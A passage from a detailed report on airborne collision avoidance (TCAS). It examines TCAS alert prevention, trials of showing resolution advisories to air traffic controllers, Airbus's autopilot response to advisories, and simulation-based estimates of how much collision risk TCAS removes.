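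Airbus automated the same idea in TCAS Alert Prevention (TCAP). When a TA sounds, TCAP can make the autopilot slow the climb or descent towards the selected level, or guide the pilot to do so. It acts before an RA, so the crew do not have to judge which traffic matters.

The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *VR-TCAP Validation report for new possible altitude capture laws*, a 2011 European study, tested the method in simulated encounters. The method reduced the chance of an RA in a 1,000-foot level-off by a factor of 30, or 70 with an added feature. The study estimated that unwanted RAs would fall from one every 1,600 flight hours to one every 50,000. Both rates are probably too high, because the study assumed an RA every 800 flight hours, about nine times as often as Drozdowski later measured. The thirtyfold reduction does not depend on that assumption, but it comes from simulation, whereas the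 airline's tenfold reduction occurred in service.

However, the method can keep two aircraft at similar heights for longer when one has to climb or descend past the other's level, because it slows the climb or descent. With all eligible aircraft equipped, RAs in encounters other than level-offs rose by about 12 per cent. A version that took the other aircraft's altitude into account reduced these RAs by 8 per cent, but required changes to the data that TCAS supplies. According to the study, the simpler version was acceptable because the problematic encounters were rare.

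Airspace designers can also move routes apart. Olszta and Olson found clusters of level-off RAs near Los Angeles and Dallas/Fort Worth, at points where arriving and departing aircraft level off 1,000 feet apart. According to the SESAR study, changes to arrival and departure procedures had reduced these RAs around some European airports, but few other airports had adopted them.

Changing TCAS to give fewer alerts would be riskier. Olszta and Olson warned that even resolution advisories issued at normal spacing can help a crew react in time if one aircraft suddenly climbs or descends. Any change to the thresholds would have to account for that lost warning time.

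### Whether nuisance alerts make pilots ignore later ones

It seems plausible that pilots who receive many unnecessary alerts will stop trusting TCAS, but the evidence for this is indirect. Crews in the American radar study rarely responded to RAs on parallel approaches, where nuisance alerts are common. However, they had other reasons not to respond, so this does not show that earlier alerts had changed their behaviour.

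Business jets receive RAs more often than airliners in the United States, and their crews followed fewer RAs in the European study. This pattern is consistent with frequent alerts reducing compliance, but differences in training, aircraft and airspace could also explain it. In EUROCONTROL's survey, few pilots cited distrust of TCAS as a reason for not following an RA. Distrust may still matter more than pilots reported, because those who trust TCAS less may be more willing to rely on eyesight.

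Most airline pilots go years without an RA, so they have little chance to get used to them. TAs are much more frequent. Airlines in Drozdowski's study recorded one TA every 10 to 16 flights, and between 95 and 238 TAs for every RA. If repeated alerts make pilots less responsive, TAs that are not followed by an RA are a more likely cause than nuisance RAs. A study that followed the same pilots over time could test this by comparing their responses with the alerts they had already received.

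## Experiments on showing cockpit advisories to controllers

Controllers usually learn of an RA only from a pilot's radio report, so they may contradict it without knowing. An RA downlink would reduce this risk by sending the RA automatically to the controller's screen. Danish investigators suggested considering a downlink in 2001, after an incident in Copenhagen, and the BFU recommended developing one after the Überlingen collision. Both recommendations appear in EUROCONTROL's *FARADS (Feasibility of ACAS RA Downlink Study)* (2007), the final report of a study that began in 2003.

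### How late the news arrives

The study estimated that an en-route controller becomes aware of an RA 30 seconds, on average, after the pilots receive it. By then, aircraft at cruising heights are often about to pass each other. The research company QinetiQ produced the estimate using a mathematical model that added up the separate technical and human delays.

Crews do not report every RA. EUROCONTROL's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Resolution Advisory (RA) Downlink Workshop Report* (2009) describes an analysis that Thierry Arino of Egis Avia presented in Berlin. Pilots had reported about half of climb and descend RAs, and about 20 per cent of the others. Some of the others did not need to be reported, because they did not take the aircraft off its clearance. In coordinated encounters, when one crew did not report, the other often did. Gerard van Es of the Dutch National Aerospace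 Laboratory examined a larger set of reports over a longer period and found that ICAO's changes to the reporting rules had made no significant difference, and that many airlines were still using outdated flight manuals.

It is harder to establish how often controllers contradict an RA. EUROCONTROL's pilot survey counted contrary instructions only when crews gave them as a reason for not following an RA, so it left out instructions that crews rightly ignored. In 2007 EUROCONTROL described the existing information on RAs as fragmented and selective, mainly because the information came from methods such as voluntary reporting.

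### From the cockpit to the controller's screen

The Mode S reports that EUROCONTROL used to study pilots' responses could also be shown on controllers' screens. They are already part of the Mode S standard, so the radar needs little new spending, but the controllers' software has to change. The main delay is the wait for the rotating antenna to point at the aircraft again and collect the report. Ground radar typically updates every 4 to 10 seconds, so the average wait is 2 to 5 seconds. QinetiQ's model, which also included the time a controller needs to notice and understand the message, estimated a total delay of nine seconds or less in 95 per cent of cases.

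TCAS also broadcasts RAs, and fixed antennas can receive these broadcasts without waiting for a radar to turn. Germany's DFS wanted a delay of no more than two seconds. By 2009 it was installing six receiving stations to cover German airspace above 10,000 feet, at first only to collect data. Older TCAS units repeat the broadcast every eight seconds. A 2013 change to the standard shortened the interval to one second for new units, but airlines did not have to modify the old ones.

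Even a short delay can leave an outdated RA on the screen, because TCAS may have since changed its advice. EUROCONTROL also warns that TCAS II and ACAS Xa use the same bits of the message differently, so the ground system must identify which system the aircraft carries. The many erroneous RA messages that radars receive are a larger problem. Jean-Marc Loscos of DSNA, the French air traffic control provider, told the Berlin workshop that software could filter out these messages, and that this had to happen before controllers saw them.

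### Simulations with working controllers

EUROCONTROL's *RADE-1 Experimental Report* (2009) describes the first experiment, held in November 2003. Thirty controllers from ten European centres watched replays of real encounters with the RAs displayed. Most thought the display would be useful, but a memory test showed no clear improvement in their understanding. The controllers could not give instructions, so the experiment could not show whether the display would change their actions.

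In the next experiment, controllers directed the traffic themselves. According to EUROCONTROL's *RADE-2A Experimental Report* (2007), twelve controllers from four centres worked in pairs at a simulator in Brétigny, France, in late 2005. One controller in each pair spoke to the pilots and separated the aircraft, while the other planned ahead and coordinated with neighbouring sectors. Each pair completed eight runs, four with the downlink and four without. The simulated pilots reported the RA immediately in half the runs and waited until "Clear of conflict" in the other half.

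Controllers normally do everything they can to prevent an RA, so the researchers had to provoke one in each run. Current and former controllers played the pilots, who flew through assigned levels, approached them too fast, or distracted the controller with requests and incorrect readbacks to try to cause a mistake. Of the 48 RAs, 25 came from fast climbs or descents towards an assigned level, and 23 from errors by pilots, controllers or both.

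On the screen, a new line above the aircraft's call sign showed "TCAS" in yellow on blue. Beside it was an arrow for a climb or descent, or a horizontal bar for a limit on vertical speed. The main results were:

| | With downlink | Without downlink |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 24 | 24 |
| Contrary instructions | 0 | 2 |
| Runs in which controllers gave traffic information | 5 | 12 |
| Runs with a loss of separation after the RA | 8 | 8 |

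Two contrary instructions, both given in runs without the downlink, are too few to show that the downlink works. Even if it made no difference, both would occur in those runs by chance about one time in four.

In one of the two cases, an aircraft was climbing fast towards FL 310, below another at FL 320. Its crew received "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", and the crew above received an RA to climb, which took them towards a third aircraft at FL 330. The controller, who did not know about the RA, saw them climbing and told them to maintain FL 320. They did not report the RA until 23 seconds after it sounded. A downlink might well have prevented the controller's instruction.

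In the other case, an aircraft had climbed through its assigned level, FL 280, and the crew of another at FL 290 followed an RA to climb, which took them towards a third aircraft at FL 300. The crew reported the RA after 17 seconds, and the controller then told them to descend to FL 290. A downlink would have given the controller earlier notice, but the controller already knew about the RA when giving this instruction. By then TCAS was also responding to the third aircraft, and it soon advised a descent too.

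Both controllers were trying to prevent a conflict with a third aircraft. A controller whose display shows only the RA would still have that reason to intervene.

### Awareness and workload

After each run, both controllers answered ten questions about the encounter. Their overall scores were not significantly better with the downlink. When the researchers separated the RAs by cause, they found that the downlink improved scores after RAs caused by errors, but not after those caused by fast climbs or descents. EUROCONTROL took this as evidence that the display improved controllers' understanding. But some questions asked for details that the display had just shown, such as the direction of the RA, so controllers may have answered partly by remembering the label.

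Controllers rated their workload about the same with and without the downlink. The researchers also counted late transfers of aircraft to the next sector, because controllers tend to delay this less urgent task when they are busy. After RAs caused by errors, late transfers were somewhat more common with the downlink, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The researchers tested whether the display held controllers' attention for too long by having the simulated pilots of other aircraft make requests just after the RA ended. Controllers answered 67 of the 80 recorded requests correctly and on time. The researchers found no sign of distraction, but the requests may have been too easy to reveal it.

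Controllers gave less traffic information when they had the downlink. The researchers had originally planned to count giving this information as good performance. After discussions with pilots and controllers, they suggested that fewer radio calls might help a crew busy following an RA. This is plausible, but they would also have counted the opposite result in the downlink's favour, so the result is weak evidence either way.

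### What the simulations could not reproduce

The controllers encountered one RA in every run of about half an hour, so they could expect it. They had an average of almost 11 years' experience, but none had seen more than four serious incidents with RAs in real work. The researchers had also just reminded them of the rules, so instructions contrary to an RA may be more common in service than in the simulation. The simulation included no false or missing RA messages, although these could determine whether controllers trust the display.

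RAs near airports are even harder to simulate. EUROCONTROL's *RADE-2T Experimental Report* (2007) covers a January 2006 trial with four approach controllers. The researchers struggled to keep the traffic realistic because aircraft at low altitude have to come very close to trigger an RA. A later European project had a similar problem at Langen, Germany. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Display and use of ACAS resolution advisory downlink on the controller working position* (2014), the simulator there could not reproduce authentic RAs, so the team collected no quantitative results. The team confirmed that the display was feasible but could not determine the best procedure, the screen design or the effect on safety.

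### The case for the display and the objections

Pilots' associations support the downlink. At the Berlin workshop, Christian Denke of the European Cockpit Association argued that it could considerably shorten the time in which controllers are unaware of an RA. He said that RAs are stressful and that pilots may report them late or inaccurately. Most controllers in the 2005 experiment also expected the downlink to help them avoid giving instructions that contradict an RA, though one rejected the idea entirely.

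IFATCA, the international controllers' federation, had opposed the downlink since 2004. In Berlin its representative, Philippe Domogala, accepted that it might sometimes improve awareness and that countries were under pressure to introduce it. If they did, IFATCA wanted them to meet five conditions:

- Controllers' legal responsibilities are clear.
- The message arrives without delay.
- It appears at the right controller's position.
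- It is compatible with ground alarms such as the conflict alert.
- False and nuisance alerts are as rare as possible.

A rotating radar cannot meet the condition on delay. The legal condition is also hard to meet, because an RA on the screen does not show that the crew are following it, so a controller might wrongly assume that responsibility for separation has passed to the pilots. Some controllers in the experiment worried that they would be blamed for saying nothing if they could see a crew ignoring an RA. The six pairs split evenly on whether the downlink, without a pilot's report, should end the controller's responsibility.

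The FAA had no plans for a display in 2009. It argued that many RAs require no change of flight path, and that the display could be confusing if crews ignored a climb or descend RA. EUROCONTROL's later radar data strengthen the second argument, because so many crews were slow to follow climb and descend RAs that an arrow on the screen would often not match the aircraft's movement.

Seven of the twelve controllers in the experiment also said that the display itself had confused them at least once. Some complained of cluttered labels. Others thought the horizontal bar meant level flight, which was wrong at the time but has been correct since "Level off" replaced "Adjust vertical speed". One pair pointed out a problem that better symbols would not solve, which is that controllers normally act on an alarm but should hold back on this one. They would need training to respond properly.

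Displaying nuisance advisories may be more useful than controllers think. Many saw little value in displaying RAs caused by fast climbs or descents, because such RAs rarely take an aircraft off its clearance. But the instruction to maintain FL 320, the stronger of the two examples in favour of the downlink, followed an RA of this kind. Filtering out these RAs would reduce distraction but could hide the start of a real conflict.

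### Countries that use it

Several air traffic control providers described their experience or plans in Berlin:

| Country | Position in 2009 |
|---|---|
| Japan | In use since 2003. Long delays and too many nuisance messages, so the display was deliberately inconspicuous and supervisors could switch it off |
| Czech Republic | On trial since May 2009, with arrows for direction. About one RA a day and no complaints from controllers |
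| Hungary | In use, with arrows for direction, which the provider considered the main benefit |
| Australia | Planned to show only "RA", without a direction |
| Germany | Collecting data, with no display expected for several years |
| United Kingdom | Using the data for later analysis, with no clear need for a display |

These were the providers' own accounts, and none included a before-and-after count of contrary instructions. The Czech provider said the display had helped controllers give traffic information and check their clearances.

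The feasibility study proposed reviewing ICAO's procedures, but EUROCONTROL dropped the proposal after one of its advisory teams objected. In April 2025, EUROCONTROL stated that ICAO had published no provisions for displaying RAs to controllers, and that some countries, which it did not name, had introduced such displays. Some of these displays showed only that an RA had occurred, while others also showed its direction. Pilots must still report RAs by radio.

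Controllers can already reduce the risk of conflicting instructions without new equipment. If two aircraft are very close and neither crew has reported an RA, EUROCONTROL advises controllers to tell them to turn. An instruction to turn cannot contradict an RA, although a crew already following an RA may be unable to turn at the same time.

### Whether it could have helped over Überlingen

No downlink could have prevented the controller's first instruction to the Tupolev, because he finished giving it just as the RAs sounded. He repeated it seven seconds later. QinetiQ's model allows nine seconds for a controller to learn of an RA, so he might have learned of these just too late. His radar picture updated about three seconds before he repeated the instruction. If that update had included the RAs and he had noticed them at once, he might not have repeated the instruction. A system that met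 Germany's two-second limit would have given him slightly longer.

Even a later warning could have helped. The controller did not hear the Boeing crew's report, but a downlink would have shown him a climb RA for the Tupolev, which he had told to descend. BFU found that the Boeing was descending at about 2,600 feet a minute (43 feet a second) by 21:35:20. If the Tupolev had levelled off ten seconds before the collision, the Boeing would have passed more than 300 feet below it.

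For that to happen, the controller would have had to tell the Tupolev's crew to follow their RA, whereas the procedure EUROCONTROL later tested only required controllers to stop giving instructions. He would also have had to be looking at the right screen, but he had turned back to the Airbus, and his backup radar system might not have displayed RAs at all. Keeping the visual conflict alert in service would have helped him far more than a downlink, because the alert would probably have appeared almost two minutes before the RAs.

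## Letting the autopilot fly the advisory

Pilots usually follow an RA by hand. They disconnect the autopilot and switch off the flight director, whose bars on the main display would otherwise keep guiding them along the old path. They then raise or lower the nose until the vertical speed needle leaves the red band, and hold it in the green without going further than necessary. IATA asks for a smooth, prompt response.

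In HindSight (2008), a EUROCONTROL magazine, the Airbus engineer Paule Botargues argued that this is an unfamiliar way to fly and adds to the stress of a startled crew. Botargues blamed surprise and stress for responses that were late, excessive or opposite to the RA. Airbus's remedy is AP/FD TCAS (autopilot/flight director TCAS), which lets the autopilot fly the RA while the pilots watch. Airbus (2023) presents it as a response to the Überlingen collision.

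### From the traffic advisory to level flight

When a TA sounds, AP/FD TCAS arms automatically, and "TCAS" appears in blue where the main display shows the autopilot's modes. According to Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*, an article for airlines, the pilot flying then calls "TCAS blue" and makes sure the automatic engine control is on. If the word does not appear, the pilot calls "TCAS, I have control" and prepares to fly any RA by hand.

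If an RA follows, the autopilot switches to its TCAS mode and aims for a vertical speed 200 feet a minute inside the green band. "Climb, climb" requires 1,500 feet a minute, so the autopilot aims for 1,700. For "Level off", the target is zero. The design Botargues described in 2008 had a margin of only 100 feet a minute. Airbus's trials showed that a needle on the very edge of the green band could mislead pilots, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, which sets requirements for such systems from any manufacturer.

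If an RA only forbids vertical speeds that the aircraft is not flying, the autopilot keeps the current vertical speed but still levels off at the altitude it was climbing or descending to, so the aircraft does not fly through its assigned level. AP/FD TCAS does not change the heading, so an aircraft can keep turning as the controller instructed while it climbs or descends to follow the RA.

The pilots check that the needle moves into the green band, and they must still report the RA to the controller. They can disconnect the autopilot at any time and fly the RA in the usual way. If the autopilot was already off when the RA sounded, the flight director's bars guide the pilot to the same target. The bars reappear automatically if the crew had switched them off. If the TCAS mode fails to engage, the pilot switches off the autopilot and the flight director and follows the coloured bands.

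After "Clear of conflict", the autopilot returns towards the altitude selected on the control panel at 1,000 feet a minute, so an aircraft that has strayed by 500 feet needs about half a minute to get back. The pilots then choose another mode or vertical speed if the controller's instructions require it. Under a procedure that Airbus announced for May 2022, crews on final approach abandon the landing if they hear any call to climb.

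### From the A380 to other aircraft

EASA certified AP/FD TCAS on the A380 in 2009, as FlightGlobal reported. An Airbus press release, reprinted by Airframer, promised that owners of the company's other fly-by-wire aircraft would be able to add it in the coming years. *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* and *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*, an online reference article last revised in June 2022, show how far it had spread:

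| Aircraft | Availability | Share with it enabled, September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| A380 and A350 | All aircraft | All |
| A330 | Standard on aircraft built since April 2012 | 33% |
| A320 family | Standard on aircraft built since February 2017 | 31% |
| A340 | Not available | None |

The shares for the A330 and A320 family have probably risen since then, because new aircraft come with the function. Airbus also found that some older aircraft already had the necessary equipment and their operators only needed to activate it.

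Other manufacturers have standards to work from. RTCA, an American standards body, published guidance in 2010 on linking autopilots to TCAS, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, has issued a specification, ED-224. But the 2022 reference article still described AP/FD TCAS as an Airbus design and listed only Airbus aircraft.

### What simulated encounters show

A European study in 2011 estimated what would happen if aircraft from every manufacturer had such a system. Airbus was among the organisations that approved the report, the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*. It measured safety by the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near midair collision with TCAS divided by the probability without it, so lower is better. In the baseline, where 20 per cent of crews ignored their RAs and the rest gave the standard response by hand, the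 risk ratio was 32.3 per cent.

The researchers then gave every TCAS aircraft an automatic response at a quarter of g and varied the delay before it began:

| Delay (seconds) | Risk ratio if all crews let the autopilot fly | Risk ratio if 20% of crews still ignore the RA |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.6% | 30.3% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 30.9% |
| 5 | 15.5% | 33.0% |
| 7 | 22.9% | 38.6% |

With a four-second delay, the risk ratio falls by almost 20 percentage points if every crew lets the autopilot fly. If the crews who ignore RAs today disconnect it, the risk ratio falls by only 1.4 points. More than nine-tenths of the benefit therefore comes from getting reluctant crews to comply, and the rest from flying the manoeuvre more accurately. The study also used a baseline with a risk ratio of 33.2 per cent, in which pilots' reaction times and accelerations varied as they do in service. More accurate flying still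 accounted for only about a ninth of the improvement.

An autopilot that responds slowly can be worse than a pilot. In the simulations, the autopilot's delay also applied when TCAS strengthened or reversed its advice, whereas pilots should respond to such changes in two and a half seconds. The study therefore recommended a delay of no more than four seconds. The 2022 reference article gives three to five seconds for Airbus's system, which would put its slowest responses outside that limit. But the simulated aircraft reached full acceleration at once, while a real autopilot can start immediately and accelerate gradually. The later SESAR requirements therefore compare responses by how far the aircraft has climbed or descended, so a gentle response can pass if it starts early enough.

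Because the autopilot flies slightly faster than the RA requires, it tends to take the aircraft a little further from its assigned level than a perfect manual response would. However, it produced a smaller proportion of deviations above 550 feet than realistic pilots did.

The researchers also tested whether a quick autopilot would allow TCAS to wait longer before giving an RA. They delayed the RA by three seconds and shortened the response time to two seconds. The risk ratio still fell by about 60 per cent from the baseline, and some unnecessary level-off RAs disappeared. In one encounter, though, the delay led to a climb instead of a descent. The climb went through the other aircraft's altitude just before that aircraft also began to climb, and the vertical gap shrank from 1,200 feet to 50. The researchers considered this kind of encounter rare and called the idea promising.

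### Whether pilots leave the autopilot on

Airbus reports that pilots like the system. According to Botargues, seven airlines saw demonstrations, and all agreed that it was a fundamental safety improvement. Airbus later analysed more than 130,000 A350 and A380 flights and found that crews had kept the autopilot on in 91 per cent of RAs. Both claims come from the manufacturer, and the second is probably based on only about 120 RAs, given Drozdowski's rate of about one every 1,050 long-haul flights.

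Independent simulator studies have had more mixed results. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found that automatic responses increased the number of runs in which pilots complied fully, but greatly reduced compliance with RAs to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Pritchett (2014), in *Can we automate compliance to Collision Avoidance resolution advisories?*, reported that pilots in an earlier study had let the autopilot fly the RA in 83 per cent of runs. They generally disconnected it when the RA was confusing and conflicted with the controller's instructions. *Attempting to automate compliance to aircraft collision avoidance advisories* (2016) found that compliance improved overall, but that pilots disconnected the autopilot in some of the situations where they had historically failed to comply when flying by hand.

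A pilot who disconnects the autopilot may still follow the RA manually, so these results do not mean that 17 per cent of RAs went unheeded. But they cast doubt on the most optimistic simulations, in which every reluctant crew complies. The SESAR requirements reasonably argue that a crew flying on autopilot can now ignore an RA by doing nothing, but would have to intervene to stop an automatic response. This should help most with crews who hesitate, and less with those who have decided to obey the controller, as the Tupolev's instructor had over Überlingen.

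Radar data from actual flights cannot yet show whether AP/FD TCAS makes crews more likely to follow RAs. Michalski and Drozdowski compared aircraft types but did not separate aircraft with the function from those without it. By Method B, crews of the A320 family were following 61 per cent of RAs after eight seconds, and crews of the Boeing 737-800 and 737-900 were following 54 per cent. For climb and descend RAs alone, the Boeing figure was higher, at 36 per cent (14 of 39) against 29 per cent (22 of 76) for the Airbuses. They found no clear difference between the two manufacturers. Only about a third of the A320 family had the function even in 2021, so these small samples could easily hide a large benefit.

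### Confusion, lost practice and faulty commands

An automatic response can leave pilots unsure what the aircraft will do next. Pritchett reported that pilots in the earlier study seemed to have trouble remembering which autopilot modes they had been using before the RA. They also had trouble recalling the speeds and altitudes the controller had assigned, because the automatic response had in effect erased those settings. According to the 2016 paper, the mode the autopilot selects afterwards may also not suit the clearance.

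The SESAR requirements partly address this. The TCAS mode must have its own label on the display, behave predictably when the RA ends and alert the crew if it fails while flying the manoeuvre. These measures make the autopilot's behaviour clearer, but the crew must still restore any other restriction themselves.

At high altitude, an aircraft may not be able to climb as fast as the RA requires. The autopilot should then keep climbing as well as it can, because the European simulations found a weak climb safer than none. But a message about the shortfall could make pilots think the system has failed and fly the opposite way. The requirements therefore call for procedures and training wherever such a message exists.

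Pilots may also lose the ability to fly an RA by hand, which they will need if the function is missing or fails. RAs are too rare to give them much practice in service, so the skill depends mainly on simulator training. Airbus wants crews to practise with and without the automatic function, and notes that evidence-based training programmes recommend TCAS practice at least once every three years. One session every three years leaves little time to practise both procedures. Mixed fleets add to the problem, because pilots may fly an aircraft with the function one day and one without it the next. The crew can check a table in the cockpit handbook before departure, and the blue "TCAS" label shows during the TA whether the function is available.

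The automation can also be wrong. In March 2014 EASA ordered airlines to switch off AP/FD TCAS on affected A330s within 15 days (EASA, *Auto Flight*, 2014). In simulator tests, the autopilot had commanded an excessive vertical speed when the crew switched autopilots during an RA. The flight director had also given the first officer excessive commands. The cause was a timing problem in one of the two guidance computers' calculations. EASA exempted A330s built with a later modification, and a third of the fleet had the function enabled by 2021, so Airbus had evidently fixed the problem.

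That fault was in carrying out an RA. The RA itself can also be wrong, for example because another aircraft reports a false altitude, and an autopilot will follow it anyway. Pilots flying by hand rarely have time to discover such an error either. Automation removes a few seconds in which a pilot might notice a problem, but it frees the pilots to watch the instruments and intervene. This trade-off is probably worthwhile, because many manual responses are weak or late.

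The system does not depend on the other aircraft having it, because TCAS coordinates its advice in the same way whether a pilot or an autopilot follows it. In the SESAR Joint Undertaking's simulations, the risk ratio still fell to 22 per cent when only half of the TCAS aircraft had a four-second automatic response, provided that all the crews who had it used it. An aircraft without TCAS can still turn a good RA into a bad one by manoeuvring unexpectedly, and the autopilot then has to follow a reversal quickly.

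### What pilots and regulators ask for

The pilots' federation, IFALPA, set conditions for automatic RA responses in *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto ACAS)* (2014). It wanted pilots to have a warning before any automatic manoeuvre and to be able to disengage the autopilot before or during an RA. It also wanted manoeuvres gentle enough to avoid injuries, and no automatic response below 1,500 feet above the ground. Airbus's system meets most of these conditions, but it uses TCAS's low-altitude limits, so it can respond to some RAs below 1,500 feet.

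The SESAR requirements let pilots interrupt an automatic response but not block it in advance, except by setting TCAS to give only traffic advisories. Without this rule, a crew could leave RAs on while intending to ignore them, and the other aircraft's TCAS would rely on a manoeuvre the crew did not make.

Regulators allow automatic responses but do not require them. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution Regulatory Overview* (2013), which collected recommendations from EASA and national authorities, found no need for special rules. The European equipment rule in force in 2025 does not require a link to the autopilot, and crews should follow an RA whether they fly it manually or with the autopilot. IATA still advises pilots to disengage the autopilot, but to follow their airline's procedures where these differ. Europe's ATM Master Plan, which sets out improvements to air traffic management,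 includes automatic responses that the pilot can override.

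## Simulated encounters and the estimate of how much risk TCAS removes

The figures for automatic responses came from simulated encounters, as do nearly all estimates of how many collisions TCAS prevents. The historical fall in the collision rate does not show how much TCAS contributed, because radar and operating procedures improved over the same decades and more aircraft began to report their altitude. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) reported that the rate for jet transports had fallen about tenfold since 1970, to roughly one collision per 100 million flight hours, although annual flight hours had more than quadrupled.

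Collisions are also too rare for a comparison over a few years to show how much TCAS reduces the risk. Kuchar and Drumm estimated that Europe would have about one every three years without TCAS. If TCAS cut the risk to a third, there would be one every nine years. The chance of no collisions in five years would then be about 19 per cent without TCAS and 57 per cent with it, so five years without one would be only weak evidence of a benefit. Carpenter (2004) pointed out in *ACAS safety studies*, a review of the research, that the benefit cannot be observed because it consists of events that did not happen.

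### From radar tracks to a risk ratio

Researchers instead build an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft come close to one another. They use it in five steps:

1. Collect thousands of hours of radar data and pick out the close encounters.
2. Work out how often different speeds, altitudes, angles and manoeuvres occur.
3. Draw random values from these distributions to create many more encounters than the radar recorded.
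4. Simulate each encounter once without TCAS and once with it, from the same starting conditions.
5. Count the near midair collisions (NMACs) in each set, meaning passes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

Lincoln Laboratory's simulator runs certified TCAS software from a manufacturer, with models of sensor errors, pilot response and aircraft motion. In 2007 it could process a million encounters in about three and a half hours.

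The encounter models have become much more detailed. MITRE's first model used 1,683 encounters from 12 radar sites and simulated only vertical motion. Lincoln Laboratory's 2008 model drew on 134 sites, according to Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008). In that model, an aircraft can change its vertical speed and rate of turn at any time, whereas earlier models allowed only one manoeuvre per encounter.

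Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, used this model to create 500,000 encounters. Without TCAS, only about three in 1,000 encounters in the model lead to an NMAC, so ordinary random sampling would have produced about 1,500 NMACs. It would have produced only about 25 when both aircraft had TCAS and both crews responded correctly, which is too few for a precise comparison. The researchers therefore used importance sampling, which draws the informative encounters more often and gives each one less weight in the total to compensate.

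The risk ratio, which compares NMACs with and without TCAS, has two parts. Unresolved risk comes from NMACs that happen with or without TCAS. Induced risk comes from NMACs that happen only with TCAS. An ICAO panel gave an example in 1993, which Carpenter quotes. Suppose that a large set of encounters would produce 100 NMACs without TCAS. With TCAS, 93 of them disappear and seven remain, but four encounters that would have ended safely become NMACs:

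risk ratio = (7 unresolved + 4 induced) / 100 = 11%

For every 100 near mid-air collisions (NMACs) that would occur without TCAS, the system prevents 93 and causes four new ones, a net reduction of 89. TCAS therefore causes four of the 11 NMACs that occur when it is in use.

A common rule of thumb is that one in ten NMACs would be a collision. Carpenter used it to convert an NMAC rate into a collision rate, without giving a derivation, but rough geometry produces a similar figure. Two medium-sized airliners, modelled as boxes 120 feet wide and 40 feet high, touch if their centres pass within 120 feet horizontally and 40 feet vertically, an area of 240 by 80 feet. That is about a tenth of the NMAC zone, which is 1,000 by 200 feet. This assumes that passes are spread evenly across the zone, and the share would be lower for small aircraft.

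The rule doesn't affect the risk ratio if the same share of near mid-air collisions (NMACs) would be actual collisions with and without TCAS. Carpenter noted that the risk ratio gets worse as the NMAC zone gets larger. No aircraft is as big as the zone, so the usual estimates probably understate TCAS's benefit slightly.

### Estimates for the software and for the whole system

A logic risk ratio measures only the collision avoidance software. It usually assumes that TCAS tracks the other aircraft perfectly and that pilots respond exactly as intended. A system risk ratio also allows for missing transponders, crews who ignore RAs, pilots who see the other aircraft, and calls to the controller. Carpenter's review gives these results:

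| Study | Situation | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE, 1980s | Whole system, 1985 traffic | 24.9% |
| MITRE, 1980s | Whole system, if every aircraft reported altitude | 5.3% |
| ICAO panel, 1993 | One aircraft with TCAS, ideal pilot response | 11% |
| EDS for Britain's air traffic control provider, 1995 | Whole system, other aircraft without TCAS | 35.5% |
| ACASA, 2002 | Software only, one aircraft with TCAS | 22.9% |
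| ACASA, 2002 | Software only, both aircraft with TCAS | 3.3% |
| ACASA, 2002 | Whole system, 63% of aircraft with TCAS | 29.9% |

MITRE used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could lead to an NMAC. It assumed that horizontal and vertical miss distances were unrelated in close encounters, and that aircraft were as likely to level off then as at any other time. Both assumptions were too simple, because controllers deliberately make aircraft level off near each other. When British researchers ran the TCAS software on real encounters from radar recordings in the late 1980s, it performed much worse than MITRE had predicted. The researchers may have counted passes as wide as 400 feet vertically and two nautical miles horizontally, which would have exaggerated the problem, but engineers still revised the software. Carpenter had lost the MITRE reports, so his account of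 them relies on ICAO papers and his memory.

Europe's ACASA project did the most complete study of the whole system. In *Final Report on Studies on the Safety of ACAS II in Europe*, Arino, Carpenter and colleagues (2002) calculated logic risk ratios with a European encounter model, then combined them with estimated probabilities for everything else in an event tree that fills about 50 printed pages. They concluded that TCAS cut the risk of collision in European airspace by a factor of about three. They expected the risk ratio to fall from 29.9 to 24.2 per cent once smaller airliners also had to carry TCAS. Installing TCAS reduced an aircraft's own risk to about 27 per cent of its previous level, almost regardless of how many other aircraft already had the system.

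Induced risk was 13.7 per cent in the software-only estimate for one equipped aircraft, which assumes ideal pilots, and 4.5 per cent for the whole system. The whole-system figure is lower because many aircraft have no TCAS and some crews ignore their RAs, which gives TCAS fewer chances to cause a collision but also means it prevents fewer.

The system estimate is more relevant to passengers but less certain. ACASA's researchers said the event tree's "result is no better than the ability to judge".

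### Late, missing and opposite responses

ACASA's researchers collected recordings of 61 RAs from aircraft. In 56 of these, the crew had to change their vertical speed, but only 31 crews reacted. None came close to the standard response. Some manoeuvred harder than the RA required. Others started late, accelerated gently and never reached the required vertical speed. When the researchers put these responses into the simulation, the logic risk ratio changed dramatically:

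| Response by all crews with TCAS | Risk ratio | Induced part |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.0% | 3.7% |
| Aggressive | 6.3% | 1.1% |
| Slow | 63.3% | 33.7% |

The risk with the slow response was seven times the risk with the standard response, and more than half of that higher risk was induced. A slow response can be worse than none when the RA takes an aircraft through the other's altitude. For example, an aircraft that would have passed 500 feet below another will be level with it if it has gained only 500 feet by the time they meet. The aggressive response gave the lowest risk in these encounters between two aircraft, but the researchers did not recommend it because larger deviations disrupt other traffic.

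The event tree gives less extreme results, because it includes other ways of avoiding a collision. For one pilot in European traffic at the time, the risk compared with having no TCAS was:

| How the pilot responds to RAs | Remaining risk |
|---|---|
| Always, and accurately | 13.2% |
| Always, with typical accuracy | 23.7% |
| Like a typical pilot, who sometimes ignores them | 27.8% |
| Always, but slowly | 36.8% |
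| Never | 45.8% |

In this estimate, TCAS halves the risk even if the pilot never follows an RA, probably because the alerts prompt the crew to look for the other aircraft and call the controller.

In Kuchar and Drumm's simulations of the Global Hawk, an unmanned aircraft flown by remote control, the risk rose sharply once the pilot took more than 10 to 15 seconds to respond. With longer delays, TCAS could make a collision more likely than flying without it.

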